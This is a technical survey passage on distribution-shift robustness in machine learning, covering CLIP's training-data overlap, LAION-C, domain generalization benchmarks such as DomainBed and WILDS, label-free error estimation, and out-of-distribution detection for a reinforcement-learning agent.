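CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, including its use of language. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated the possible causes of its robustness. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They then trained some models on the pictures with captions, as CLIP does, and others on the same pictures with class labels. Both kinds of model followed the usual trend for ImageNet networks, so the captions added no robustness.

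In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues trained a network without a language model on 15 million captioned pictures from the web. It learned first from the pictures alone, and then from class labels that they assigned by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet classes. This network was about as accurate and robust as one trained with CLIP's method on the same collection. They concluded that the variety of the training pictures accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness, and that language helps only indirectly, by making it practical to use pictures that nobody has labelled. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) supports this conclusion, reporting that CLIP models trained on any of six web collections are robust, while those trained on the captioned ImageNet pictures are not.

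This explanation raises the possibility that ImageNet-R is not out-of-distribution for models trained on the web, which contains many drawings, toys and tattoos. Such a model may recognise a cartoon lighthouse because it has already seen many of them. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues ran into this problem in 2020. A network trained on a billion Instagram pictures cut the error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram has plenty of artwork, and without access to the training pictures they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a real distribution shift for this network. Training on a larger version of ImageNet, which they treated as the more controlled comparison, had hardly helped.

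Radford and colleagues looked for test pictures that had leaked into CLIP's training data. Across 35 datasets, a median of 2.2% of the test pictures had near-duplicates in the training set, and the largest estimated effect on any overall score was 0.6 points. Outsiders could not repeat the check because OpenAI did not release the data, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out. Even if the figures are right, they only rule out a large effect from copies. A search for duplicates cannot show whether the training set contains other pictures of the same kind, which is the more serious question.

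The CLIP paper reports that CLIP scored 88% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, less than a very simple classifier that works on the raw pixels. Radford and colleagues searched the training data and found almost no pictures resembling these digits. They concluded that CLIP does little about the underlying brittleness of deep learning and instead relies on a training set so varied that everything will be "effectively in-distribution", which they called a naive assumption.

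Li, Klein and colleagues extended the argument to ImageNet-C. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, and easily found images with the same kinds of noise, blur, weather and compression. They also cite two studies by Mayilvahanan and co-authors as evidence that LAION-400M overlaps with the test sets based on a change of style. A good score on blurred photographs is not evidence that a model can handle something new if it saw blurred photographs in training.

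But the presence of such pictures does not show how much they contribute to the scores. The web contains both drawings and blurred photographs. CLIP is unusually robust to drawings, but *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* reports that it is not unusually robust to the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Exposure alone cannot explain both results, unless drawings are much more common in the data or have more useful captions.

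The importance of the dispute depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants software to recognise sketches can be satisfied with CLIP's score, whatever its source. But the 2016 agenda concerned changes that a system's builders had not foreseen, and a test of those has to contain something absent from the model's training data.

### LAION-C

Li, Klein and colleagues tried to build such a test for models trained on the web. Realistic damage was no longer suitable, so they invented six distortions that are unlikely to occur in ordinary pictures:

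- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another small picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the picture sideways and displaces its colours.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture with short, bent strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other pictures.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.

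Each corruption has five severity levels, as in ImageNet-C. The task is easier in one respect, because there are only 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. The full set has about 131,000 pictures.

Three pieces of evidence suggest that LAION-C is less familiar to these models than ImageNet-C. The first is the search of LAION-400M. The second is that models do worse on it, though this is weak evidence because a distortion can also lower accuracy by destroying information. The third is a standard measure of the distance between two collections of pictures, computed from CLIP's features. LAION-C is about 70 from the web pictures, and ImageNet-C is about 40. To check that the distorted pictures could still be recognised, the team trained one large model on the distortions. Its average accuracy over the six types rose from 57% to 88%, so most of the necessary information had survived.

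They also tested 19 people in a laboratory. Each person saw a picture for two and a half seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons.

| Model or observer | ImageNet | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-G (large vision transformer) | 89.8% | 67.5% |
| EVA-02-L (large vision transformer) | 90.1% | 66.8% |
| ViT-L, trained as CLIP and then on ImageNet | 88.3% | 57.8% |
| GPT-4o | Not given | 54.1% |
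| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Not given | 50.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet only | 81.2% | 19.9% |
| Best person | Not tested | 55.2% |
| Average person | Not tested | 47.0% |

The best models beat the best person by 12 points overall, whereas a few years earlier people had been far ahead on damaged pictures. But on mosaics the best person scored 58.0% and the best model 53.6%, and on glitched pictures they were almost level. The models' advantage comes from the other distortions, especially the stickers, shapes and checkerboards. At the highest severity the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that models then guess from what remains of the background. Such guesses work in the test because a boat, for example, is usually on water, but they would fail if the boat were in a car park.

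ImageNet-C no longer separates the strongest models well. Their scores level off near the top on a version with the same 16 classes as LAION-C, but remain widely spread on LAION-C itself. Li, Klein and colleagues compared nine models trained on a LAION collection of web images. The standard deviation of the models' accuracies was about 27 percentage points on LAION-C and averaged about 10 on other common test sets, even though those sets have 200 to 1,000 classes. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the two benchmarks ranked about five out of six pairs in the same order, so ImageNet-C still gives some information about which models are more robust.

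These results date from June 2025, and the general-purpose models among them, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are from 2024, several generations behind the models of late 2026. At that time, the best score on LAION-C was 20 points below the score of the model trained on its distortions. How long LAION-C stays useful will depend partly on whether its pictures end up in training data. Li, Klein and colleagues ask researchers not to train on them, and Hendrycks and Dietterich made the same request for ImageNet-C, but LAION-C is public and developers now collect billions of training pictures from the web.

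## WILDS and the tests of domain generalization

The altered ImageNet sets change only the test pictures, and researchers can train their networks on almost any data. Tests of domain generalization also fix the training data, which come from several domains, and give each example a domain label. Ordinary training by empirical risk minimization (ERM) pools the examples and ignores these labels. The tests show whether a method that uses the domain labels can do better than ERM on a new domain.

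### PACS

In 2017 a popular test was VLCS, which combines photographs of five kinds of object from four existing collections. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, argued that it was too easy. They took AlexNet, already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on the pooled domains, ignoring their differences. It averaged 72.0% on the unseen domain, while the best earlier method designed for the task averaged 68.6%. (The comparison favours AlexNet somewhat, because the earlier methods worked on fixed features and AlexNet could adjust all its layers.)

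They also doubted that VLCS had a practical purpose. Photographs are plentiful, so a developer can usually collect some from the target domain. Sketches and paintings in a particular style are scarcer.

The PACS dataset has 9,991 images of seven classes, such as dogs, guitars and houses, in four domains (photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches). A network is trained on three domains and tested on the fourth, and this is repeated with each domain as the test set. Compared with training and testing in the same domain, accuracy fell by an average of 20.2 points on PACS and 10.0 on VLCS.

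Li and colleagues also proposed a method that divides a network's weights into a part shared by all domains and a part specific to each, then uses only the shared part on a new domain. The method scored 69.2% on PACS, compared with 67.1% for ordinary training, and almost the same as ordinary training on VLCS.

### Colored MNIST and invariant risk minimization

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts with an imagined network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so the network learns to recognise the background and fails on a cow at the beach. If the pictures came from two countries, with 80% of the cows on grass in one and 90% in the other, the difference would be a sign that the link between cows and grass is unstable. Pooling the pictures would hide this difference.

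Their test, Colored MNIST, turns the example into a task with handwritten digits:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another.
2. Switch the label of a random quarter of the images, so that the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time.
3. Colour each image red or green. The colour matches the label in 90% of images in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

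Colour is the better predictor of the label in training, with an average accuracy of 85%, but a model that relies on it alone misclassifies 90% of the test images.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

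Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. The practical version adds a penalty to ERM:

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_{e}\left(R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\bigl\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\bigr\|^2\right).$$

Here $R^e(\Phi)$ is the average loss of the model $\Phi$ in environment $e$, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and $w$ multiplies the model's output. If scaling all outputs slightly up or down would lower the loss in an environment, the gradient is not zero and the penalty is positive.

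Colored MNIST shows how this works if the labels are written as −1 and 1 and the loss is squared error. Where colour is right 90% of the time, the best predictions from colour alone are 0.8 for one colour and −0.8 for the other. Where it is right 80% of the time, they are 0.6 and −0.6. A model that predicts 0.7 and −0.7 is too close to zero in the first environment and too far from zero in the second, so the penalty is positive in both. The digit's shape is right 75% of the time in both environments, so the best predictions from shape are 0.5 and −0.5 in each, and the penalty is zero. With a large $\lambda$, ignoring colour gives a lower total loss, even though it raises the error on the training data.

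The penalty checks only whether rescaling the outputs would help, and a model can pass this check while using colour. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, worked out a case in which shape gives the right label 90% of the time everywhere, and colour does so 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. When colour is right only 10% of the time, a model that uses shape alone has a loss of 0.18, ERM has 0.28, and the practical version of IRM with the strictest penalty has 0.38. The IRM model is slightly overconfident when shape and colour agree and underconfident when they disagree, and these errors cancel out in the penalty. Adding more training environments does not help if colour is right more than 72% of the time in each. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on a version of Colored MNIST with these proportions,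 IRM did about as badly as ERM rather than worse.

Small samples cause another problem, because chance differences between environments make even a stable relation look slightly unstable. In an example with three environments, Kamath and colleagues changed the proportions by at most half a percentage point. The strict penalty then left only a model that predicts zero for every image.

### CORAL and group optimization

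CORAL, short for correlation alignment, also adds a penalty to ERM, but it compares features without using the labels. *Deep CORAL* (2016) introduced the neural network version for domain adaptation. *Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Domain Adaptation Techniques for Image Recognition* (2021) gives the penalty as

$$\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_S-C_T\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $C_S$ and $C_T$ are their covariance matrices in the source and target domains. The double bars, with the square, mean the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. Suppose a network has two features, one of which responds to the strength of the stain on a tissue slide. If its variance is 4 in one hospital and 1 in another, and the other entries agree, the penalty is 9/16. The network can lower it by making the feature less sensitive to the stain. In tests of domain generalization,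 researchers apply CORAL to the training domains and match the means of the features as well.

Domain-adversarial training has the same aim but uses a domain classifier to find the differences. Arjovsky and colleagues objected that such methods can enforce the wrong kind of invariance, because a feature that determines the answer may be more common in one domain than in another.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) keeps the ordinary loss but changes how the groups count. Under ERM, a small group has little influence. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

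$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\bigl[L(\theta;x,y)\bigr],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$. Suppose one group makes up 95% of the data. A model with 5% error on this group and 40% on the rest has an average error of 6.75%. Another model, with errors of 8% and 20%, averages 8.6%. If we treat error as the loss, ERM prefers the first model and group DRO the second. In practice, training gives more weight to the groups with larger errors. Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh and co-authors studied the method for neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). One of their datasets was Waterbirds, in which they could vary the backgrounds behind the birds and the sizes of the groups.

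Group DRO is useful when a group is rare in the training data but present. It protects less well against a misleading feature that helps prediction in every training domain. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, minimising the worst error across the training domains amounts to minimising some weighted average of the errors in those domains. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training domains, so no weighting of the two domains would lead a model to favour shape.

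### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalization, but had tested them on different datasets with different networks. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz of Facebook AI Research, who had also worked on IRM, compared nine of them under the same conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Their software, DomainBed, included ERM, IRM, CORAL, group DRO, domain-adversarial training, a variant of it, and three other methods. The seven datasets were Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST (digits turned by different angles), PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita (animals photographed by automatic cameras) and DomainNet.

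Every method has settings to choose, such as the size of the training steps or the weight of a penalty. In ordinary machine learning, a researcher sets aside some data from the same distribution as the test and picks the settings that do best on them. In domain generalization, no such data should be available. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore compared three rules:

- Training-domain validation holds back a fifth of each training domain and picks the model that is most accurate on these examples.
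- Leave-one-domain-out validation holds back each training domain in turn, picks the settings with the best average on the domains held back, and retrains on all of them.
- Test-domain validation picks the model that does best on examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not consider this a valid way to compare methods and included it only as a reference.

They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets, followed by two results for Colored MNIST alone.

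| Selection rule | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8% | 63.9% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test domain | 68.9% | 69.1% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the rules. With training-domain validation, ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison. It scored 85.7% on PACS, against a previous best of 84.5%, and 67.5% on Office-Home, against 65.5%. They suspected that ERM did better because they used a larger network (ResNet-50 instead of the usual ResNet-18), varied distortions of the training images and careful tuning. They acknowledged that other methods might improve with the same treatment.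 Even so, the study showed that a gain over a weakly trained ERM model is little evidence of a method's value.

### How test data enlarged the earlier gains

The last two columns show how much the selection rule can matter. IRM is 0.2 points behind ERM when selection uses the training domains and 11.7 points ahead when it uses the test domain.

With training-domain validation, a network that uses colour scores about 85% on held-out images and one that uses shape scores at most 75%, so the first is selected. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) confirms that on Colored MNIST, networks with higher validation accuracy tend to have lower accuracy on the changed data. With test-domain validation, the network that uses shape scores much higher. But this uses the test data to show that colour is misleading, which IRM was supposed to learn from the training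 environments. ERM gains less from test-domain validation because fewer of its settings produce a network that ignores colour.

(ERM scores 52.0% here and not 17.1% because DomainBed holds out each of the three environments in turn. When one of the two original training environments is held out, the remaining two contradict each other about colour, so even ERM learns to use shape.)

The original comparison was also uneven. According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy on the test environment but ERM's arbitrarily. Later work still tuned on test data. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) reports that on one version of Colored MNIST, all the methods it compares work only when tuned on the test domain, and calls this a limitation of current approaches.

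Selection on test data mattered less on the other datasets. On PACS, it raised ERM's accuracy from 85.7% to 87.1% and IRM's only from 84.4% to 84.6%. Weak baselines probably explain more of the earlier gains there, but the exact share is impossible to work out because some researchers didn't report how they chose their settings.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, since the rule also depends on an assumption about how the test domain resembles the training domains. They questioned the datasets too, because someone who wanted to classify cartoons would label a few, and because it is not obvious that a network trained on photographs should recognise cartoons at all. They suggested more realistic tests, such as medical images from different hospitals.

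### WILDS

Five months later, in December 2020, Koh and colleagues released WILDS, a collection of ten datasets based on distribution shifts that occur in real applications. Most of the 23 authors were at Stanford, and they worked with experts in the relevant fields to choose and adapt the data. Each dataset had to come from a realistic use, contain training data from several domains for methods to learn from, and show a large drop in performance when the domain changed. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that also supported AI safety research, helped pay for WILDS and the 2019 work on group DRO.

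WILDS treats all data as a mixture of domains. If $P_d$ is the distribution of domain $d$, then

$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d \qquad\text{and}\qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}P_d ,$$

and only the shares $q_d$ change. In domain generalization, the test domains have a share of zero in training, as when a model trained at some hospitals is used at another. The usual measure is average performance on the new domains. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in the training data, but perhaps rarely, and the measure is performance on the worst one. Some datasets combine the two. The satellite images in FMoW, for example, come from later years than the training images, and the score is the accuracy in the worst region of the world.

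The table gives the scores of models trained with ERM. They are percentages except for PovertyMap, where the score is a correlation.

| Dataset | Task | What changes | Reference score | Score after the change | Source of the reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Identify animals in camera-trap photos | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 | Training cameras |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour tissue | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | Training hospitals |
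| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment of cells | Laboratory batch | 39.8 | 29.9 | Same test data |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict a molecule's test results | Molecular structure | 34.4 | 27.2 | Random split of all data |
| GlobalWheat | Find the heads of wheat plants | Country | 63.3 | 49.6 | Same test data |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Group mentioned | 92.2 | 56.0 | Average over comments |
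| FMoW | Identify land use from satellites | Year and region | 48.6 | 32.3 | Same test data |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellites | Country, urban or rural | 0.60 | 0.45 | Same test data |
| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating | Reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 | Average over reviews |
| Py150 | Complete Python code | Code repository | 75.4 | 67.9 | Training repositories |

Each dataset has a measure suited to its application. The iWildCam score weights rare and common species equally because conservationists care most about the rare ones, and the Amazon score on shifted data is the accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile.

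### Measuring the gap fairly

The last column matters because a lower score in a new domain does not prove that the change of domain caused the drop. The GlobalWheat models are trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are harder to tell apart. If the North American fields are denser, even a model trained only on North American wheat would score lower on them than a model trained on European wheat scores on European fields.

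Koh and colleagues argued that a fair comparison keeps the test data fixed and changes only the training data. Ideally, one model would train on the original domains and another on an equal amount of data from the test domain. There is seldom enough data for this, so on four datasets they trained the second model on a mixture of both, usually replacing some of the original examples so that the total stayed about the same. On GlobalWheat, this model scored 63.3% on the test fields, while the model trained only on the original domains scored 49.6%. The 13.7-point gap is therefore due to the missing training data, not the difficulty of the fields.

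The best-known figures in WILDS are from Camelyon17, where a model detected tumour tissue with 93.2% accuracy on new images from the training hospitals and 70.3% on images from a different hospital. This comparison does not control for the difficulty of the slides, so some of the drop could be due to harder slides at the test hospital. There was also only one test hospital, and accuracy there had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across training runs.

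The CivilComments gap is also hard to interpret because its two figures measure different things. The 92.2% is accuracy on all comments. The 56.0% is the model's lowest accuracy on either the toxic or the harmless comments that mention one of eight groups, such as women, Muslims or Black people. If the model is generally worse at recognising one of the two kinds of comment, the second figure will be lower whichever group is mentioned.

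Two distribution shifts together can reduce accuracy more than either alone. On FMoW, Koh and colleagues found that accuracy differed between regions only when they tested on images taken after the training years.

### Specialised methods on WILDS

Koh and colleagues trained CORAL, IRM and group DRO on the same data. The clear success was group DRO on CivilComments, the kind of problem it was designed for, where it raised the worst-group score from 56.0% to 70.0%. CORAL and IRM also improved the score, to 65.6% and 66.3%, but Koh and colleagues attributed these gains to their software, which gave the models more examples from the rare group.

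On the other nine datasets, the methods generally did no better than ERM and sometimes did much worse. CORAL scored 1.8 points above ERM on iWildCam but 9.3 points below it on the OGB-MolPCBA molecule dataset. On RxRx1, IRM scored 8.2%, compared with 29.9% for ERM. All three methods scored below ERM on Camelyon17, though results varied too much between runs to rank them.

This result agrees with DomainBed's and comes from more varied data. It does not settle how well the methods work, because CORAL was designed for domain adaptation and group DRO for subpopulation shift, and most of the datasets test something else.

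Results on the two benchmarks favor different ways of choosing settings. In DomainBed, validating on the training domains gave better results than holding out a whole domain. WILDS includes a validation set from domains that are in neither the training nor the test data, such as other cameras, and Koh and colleagues found that choosing settings on this set worked as well as validating on the training domains, or better. One likely reason for the difference is the number of domains. One new camera resembles another fairly well, but accuracy on cartoons is a poor guide to accuracy on sketches.

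WILDS also came with a Python package that downloads the data, supplies a default model for each dataset and computes the official scores. The main public leaderboard is for training methods that use the default models and no outside data. Submissions that use other networks or extra training data go on a separate leaderboard, because otherwise a better score could come from the network or the data rather than the method.

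### The datasets left out

Since Koh and colleagues kept only datasets with a large drop, WILDS cannot show how often distribution shift does harm. They described several cases that they had examined and left out:

- **Amazon and Yelp reviews.** They tested changes of product category and time on Amazon, and of user and time on Yelp. Many of these changes caused only modest drops.
- **BDD100K.** These are images from cars. The task was to say which kinds of object were present, and changes of weather, time and place caused no substantial drop. Earlier studies had found drops on the same images for harder tasks, such as locating the objects.
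- **New York police stops.** The task was to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of having a weapon actually had one. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and places, but training a model specifically on the worst-served group did not help. Koh and colleagues concluded that the data were noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. (They made clear that they opposed the policy.)
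- **ENCODE.** The task was to predict where proteins bind to DNA in new types of cell. Performance did generally drop, but no model could fit all the cell types at once, and some were much harder than others, so they could not measure the effect of the shift properly.

The rule makes sense for a benchmark meant to improve methods, since a method cannot close a gap that does not exist. But an average gap over the ten datasets would not measure the risk to a typical system. The omitted cases cannot be used to estimate how often shifts cause harm either, because they are only examples of what Koh and colleagues tried. They do show that a realistic change of place, time or user is often harmless, and that its effect depends on the task as well as the data.

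### Adding unlabelled data

In many applications, unlabelled data from new domains are easy to get. Hundreds of thousands of camera traps are in use, for example, but people have labelled the photos from only a few. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets without changing the labelled data or the scoring. iWildCam gained 819,120 photos from 3,215 more cameras, and Camelyon17 gained 600,030 images from the test hospital. The extension left out Py150, because code completion data always include the answer, and RxRx1, because unlabelled data are not usually available for its task.

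When a model can also train on examples from the test domain, the task becomes domain adaptation, as in the research before 2016. Sagawa and colleagues tested three kinds of method: making the features of different domains alike, training a model on its own predictions for unlabelled data, and first training a network on the unlabelled data alone. All three had worked on shifts such as the one from photographs to sketches.

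Many of these methods did no better on WILDS than ordinary training without the extra data. The only clear successes were on Camelyon17 and FMoW. The successful methods relied heavily on distorted copies of the images, which are easy to make for photographs but not for text or molecules. Even on images, the same methods failed when the task was to estimate wealth or find wheat heads. Further training of a language model on unlabelled text had helped in earlier work but did not help on the comments or reviews.

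### Pretrained networks and newer tests

Pretraining on a large outside dataset can reduce the gap before any special method is applied, although the benefit varies. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) starts from a pretrained ResNet-50. On Camelyon17, ERM reached an average accuracy of 88.7% and a worst accuracy of 68.3%. The paper's new method reached 96.7% and 90.9%, which suggests that hard slides explain little of the original drop. (The 88.7% is not directly comparable with the 70.3% in WILDS, because the networks and reporting methods differ.) On iWildCam, the same pretrained network scored 31.3% with ERM and 32.7% with the new method, both close to the 31.0% that Koh and colleagues reported five years earlier.

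The older tests may no longer contain much that is new to larger models. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the domains within standard benchmarks are poorly separated, as Li and colleagues complained of VLCS in 2017. It also notes that CLIP scores highly on these benchmarks without further training, possibly because its web data included similar pictures. As a harder test, it trains CLIP further on ImageNet and then measures its accuracy on a wider range of datasets, with larger changes in appearance and new classes. This does not fully solve the problem, since further training cannot undo any earlier exposure to similar pictures. The new classes also make it harder to tell whether the change in appearance caused a failure.

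*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) extends the tests to models that combine several types of input. It introduces MMDG-Bench, which, like DomainBed, holds the networks, data splits and selection rules fixed. It compares nine methods on six datasets and also tests them with corrupted or missing inputs.

*Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) points out that when iWildCam is scored by accuracy at the worst location, a single mistake can determine the result, because some test cameras took only a handful of photos. The official score avoids this by averaging over species. The paper's method departs from strict domain generalization because it uses a summary of the unlabelled images from each test camera.

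Researchers still test new methods on the original benchmarks. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) follows the DomainBed rules on five of the seven datasets, with training-domain validation and a ResNet-50. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses the official iWildCam splits but a lighter set-up than the official one, so its scores are useful mainly for comparing the methods it tests.

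Shared datasets and rules have not made results comparable across papers. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2.1 points on PACS, 4.2 on VLCS and 3.1 on Office-Home. It keeps the main part of a pretrained network fixed so that differences between methods come from their training objectives. This is a reasonable control, but ERM then scores only 62.2% on PACS. In DomainBed, where ERM fine-tuned an entire ResNet-50, it scored 85.7%.

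## Why some parts of the 2016 problem drew many papers and others few

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" asked for accurate models and good detectors, but also for estimates of a model's error on unlabelled data, agents that cope with change, and sensible behaviour after a detector flags an unfamiliar input. Researchers have written much less about the last three. As a rough measure, OpenOOD v1.5 compares 40 methods, most of them for recognising unfamiliar images, while a 2025 benchmark for estimating error without labels compares ten, which are almost all the practical ones.

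One explanation is that researchers took up the parts that had a cheap test everyone could share.

| Part of the 2016 problem | Shared test | What a researcher needs for one result |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | CIFAR-10 against other datasets, 2016 | A trained classifier and two public datasets |
| Staying accurate on changed data | PACS, 2017; ImageNet-C, 2018 | A trained classifier and a labelled test set |
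| Estimating error without labels | ODP-Bench, 2025 | Dozens of trained classifiers for each test set |
| Detecting change around an agent | Several since 2021, none dominant | A simulator, a trained agent and a set of faults |
| Acting safely after an alarm | None in wide use | The same, plus a helper or a safe fallback |

A 2021 study by Bernard Koch, Emily Denton and co-authors makes this plausible. They examined which datasets machine learning papers used between 2015 and 2020, and found that researchers working on a given task increasingly concentrated on a few datasets, many of which came from other tasks. Out-of-distribution detection fits this pattern, since its standard tests reuse images collected for classification.

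The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, lists what makes a benchmark popular: a single number on a familiar scale, low initial scores, clean software and no mixing of several kinds of data. A weakness in any one of these can stop people from using it. Researchers also prefer benchmarks that others already use, so popular ones become more popular. The 2016 proposal for a reinforcement learning agent that interprets speech would have failed just by mixing kinds of data, since few researchers know both fields.

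### Estimating error without labels

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier papers on this task had used different models, datasets and measures. The benchmark, released that October, supplies 1,444 trained models and 29 test sets with changed data. Each method receives a model, labelled validation data and an unlabelled test set, and must return either an estimate of the model's accuracy or a score that rises with accuracy.

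One of the simplest methods uses a confidence threshold. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the validation images, and its confidence is above 0.62 on the same share of them. If its confidence is above 0.62 on only 70% of the images from a new hospital, the predicted accuracy is 70%. Another method measures how often separately trained models agree. It relies on the observation that agreement and accuracy tend to fall together, whereas the 2016 agreement formula required independent errors.

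Yu and colleagues scored each method by rank correlation, which is 1 if the method ranks the models correctly by accuracy and −1 if it reverses the order. They called a method effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7.

| Test set | What changes | Effective methods, out of ten | Confidence threshold | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
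| ImageNetV2 | Collection of the pictures | 5 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| FMoW | Year and region | 4 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| iWildCam | Camera | 0 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 2 | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| CelebA | Mix of sex and hair colour | 0 | 0.39 | 0.16 |

Yu and colleagues concluded that current methods work on artificial corruption and generally fail on natural changes. This describes the average method fairly but understates the best one, agreement, which was effective on 20 of the 29 test sets, many of them natural. The worst failures came with subpopulation shift. In CelebA, a collection of faces, most blond people in the training data are women. Models therefore classify blond men as not blond with high confidence, and a method that relies on confidence misses the error.

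Even a perfect rank correlation would not fully meet the 2016 goal. It would help a hospital choose between models, but the chosen model might be right 90% of the time or 40%. The ten methods also leave out an obvious comparison, ranking the models by their accuracy on ordinary data. That would work very well on ImageNetV2, because Recht and colleagues found that the order of the networks hardly changed.

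*ODP-Bench* is a problem for the explanation that researchers favored tasks that were easy to test, because its data come from existing collections such as ImageNet-C, PACS and WILDS. Researchers could have built a similar test years earlier by hiding the labels, so a lack of data cannot be the reason they neglected the task.

The number of models needed may still be part of the reason. One classifier and 10,000 pictures give 10,000 scores to rank in a detection test but only one accuracy to predict in error estimation, so Yu and colleagues needed between 30 and 120 models for each dataset.

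### Detecting change around an agent

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, which makes detection harder to test. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a simple game in which the agent lands a spacecraft by firing its engines. The agent receives eight numbers, including the spacecraft's position, speed and tilt. The researchers fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights, then tested them on 20 flights for each of nine faults, with the fault starting a third of the way through each flight.

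A craft's readings change with altitude, so a detector whose score rises during every flight could appear to detect a fault that begins late. Mittag and colleagues controlled for this by comparing each faulty flight with a normal one at the same moments. In that comparison, a detector that measures how quickly similar flights diverge had an average AUROC of 53.9%, barely better than guessing.

| Fault | AUROC of the best detector for that fault |
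|---|---|
| Noise in the readings | 99.9% |
| Readings that drop to zero at random | 99.8% |
| Exaggerated movement at every step | 92.7% |
| An engine command that sticks | 91.9% |
| Movement that becomes gradually more exaggerated | 86.9% |
| Readings that arrive late | 69.7% |
| Exaggerated movement only while the main engine fires | 63.6% |

The hardest faults to detect leave each reading plausible on its own. A late reading, for example, is a normal reading from a moment earlier. Detecting it requires an estimate of what should have followed the agent's last action. The best detector overall, which averages 87.4%, does this by predicting the next reading and measuring the error.

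These results come from one game and one trained agent, and Mittag and colleagues present them as a demonstration. For five of the nine faults, they altered the recording after the flight, so the craft never flew with the fault. The scores therefore measure whether a detector picks up a change, but don't show whether the change would have caused a crash. The image tests similarly measure whether a detector picks up unusual inputs, without showing whether those inputs lead to bad performance.

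Similar benchmarks preceded *OOD-RL-Bench*. Mittag and colleagues cite two from 2021, one by Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro and another by Danesh and Fern, and tests from 2023 and 2024 with other kinds of change. A public test was evidently not enough to create a large field. Easy-to-run tests can explain why some parts of the problem drew more papers only if what matters is that researchers agree on one test, and five years of separate benchmarks suggest that they did not.

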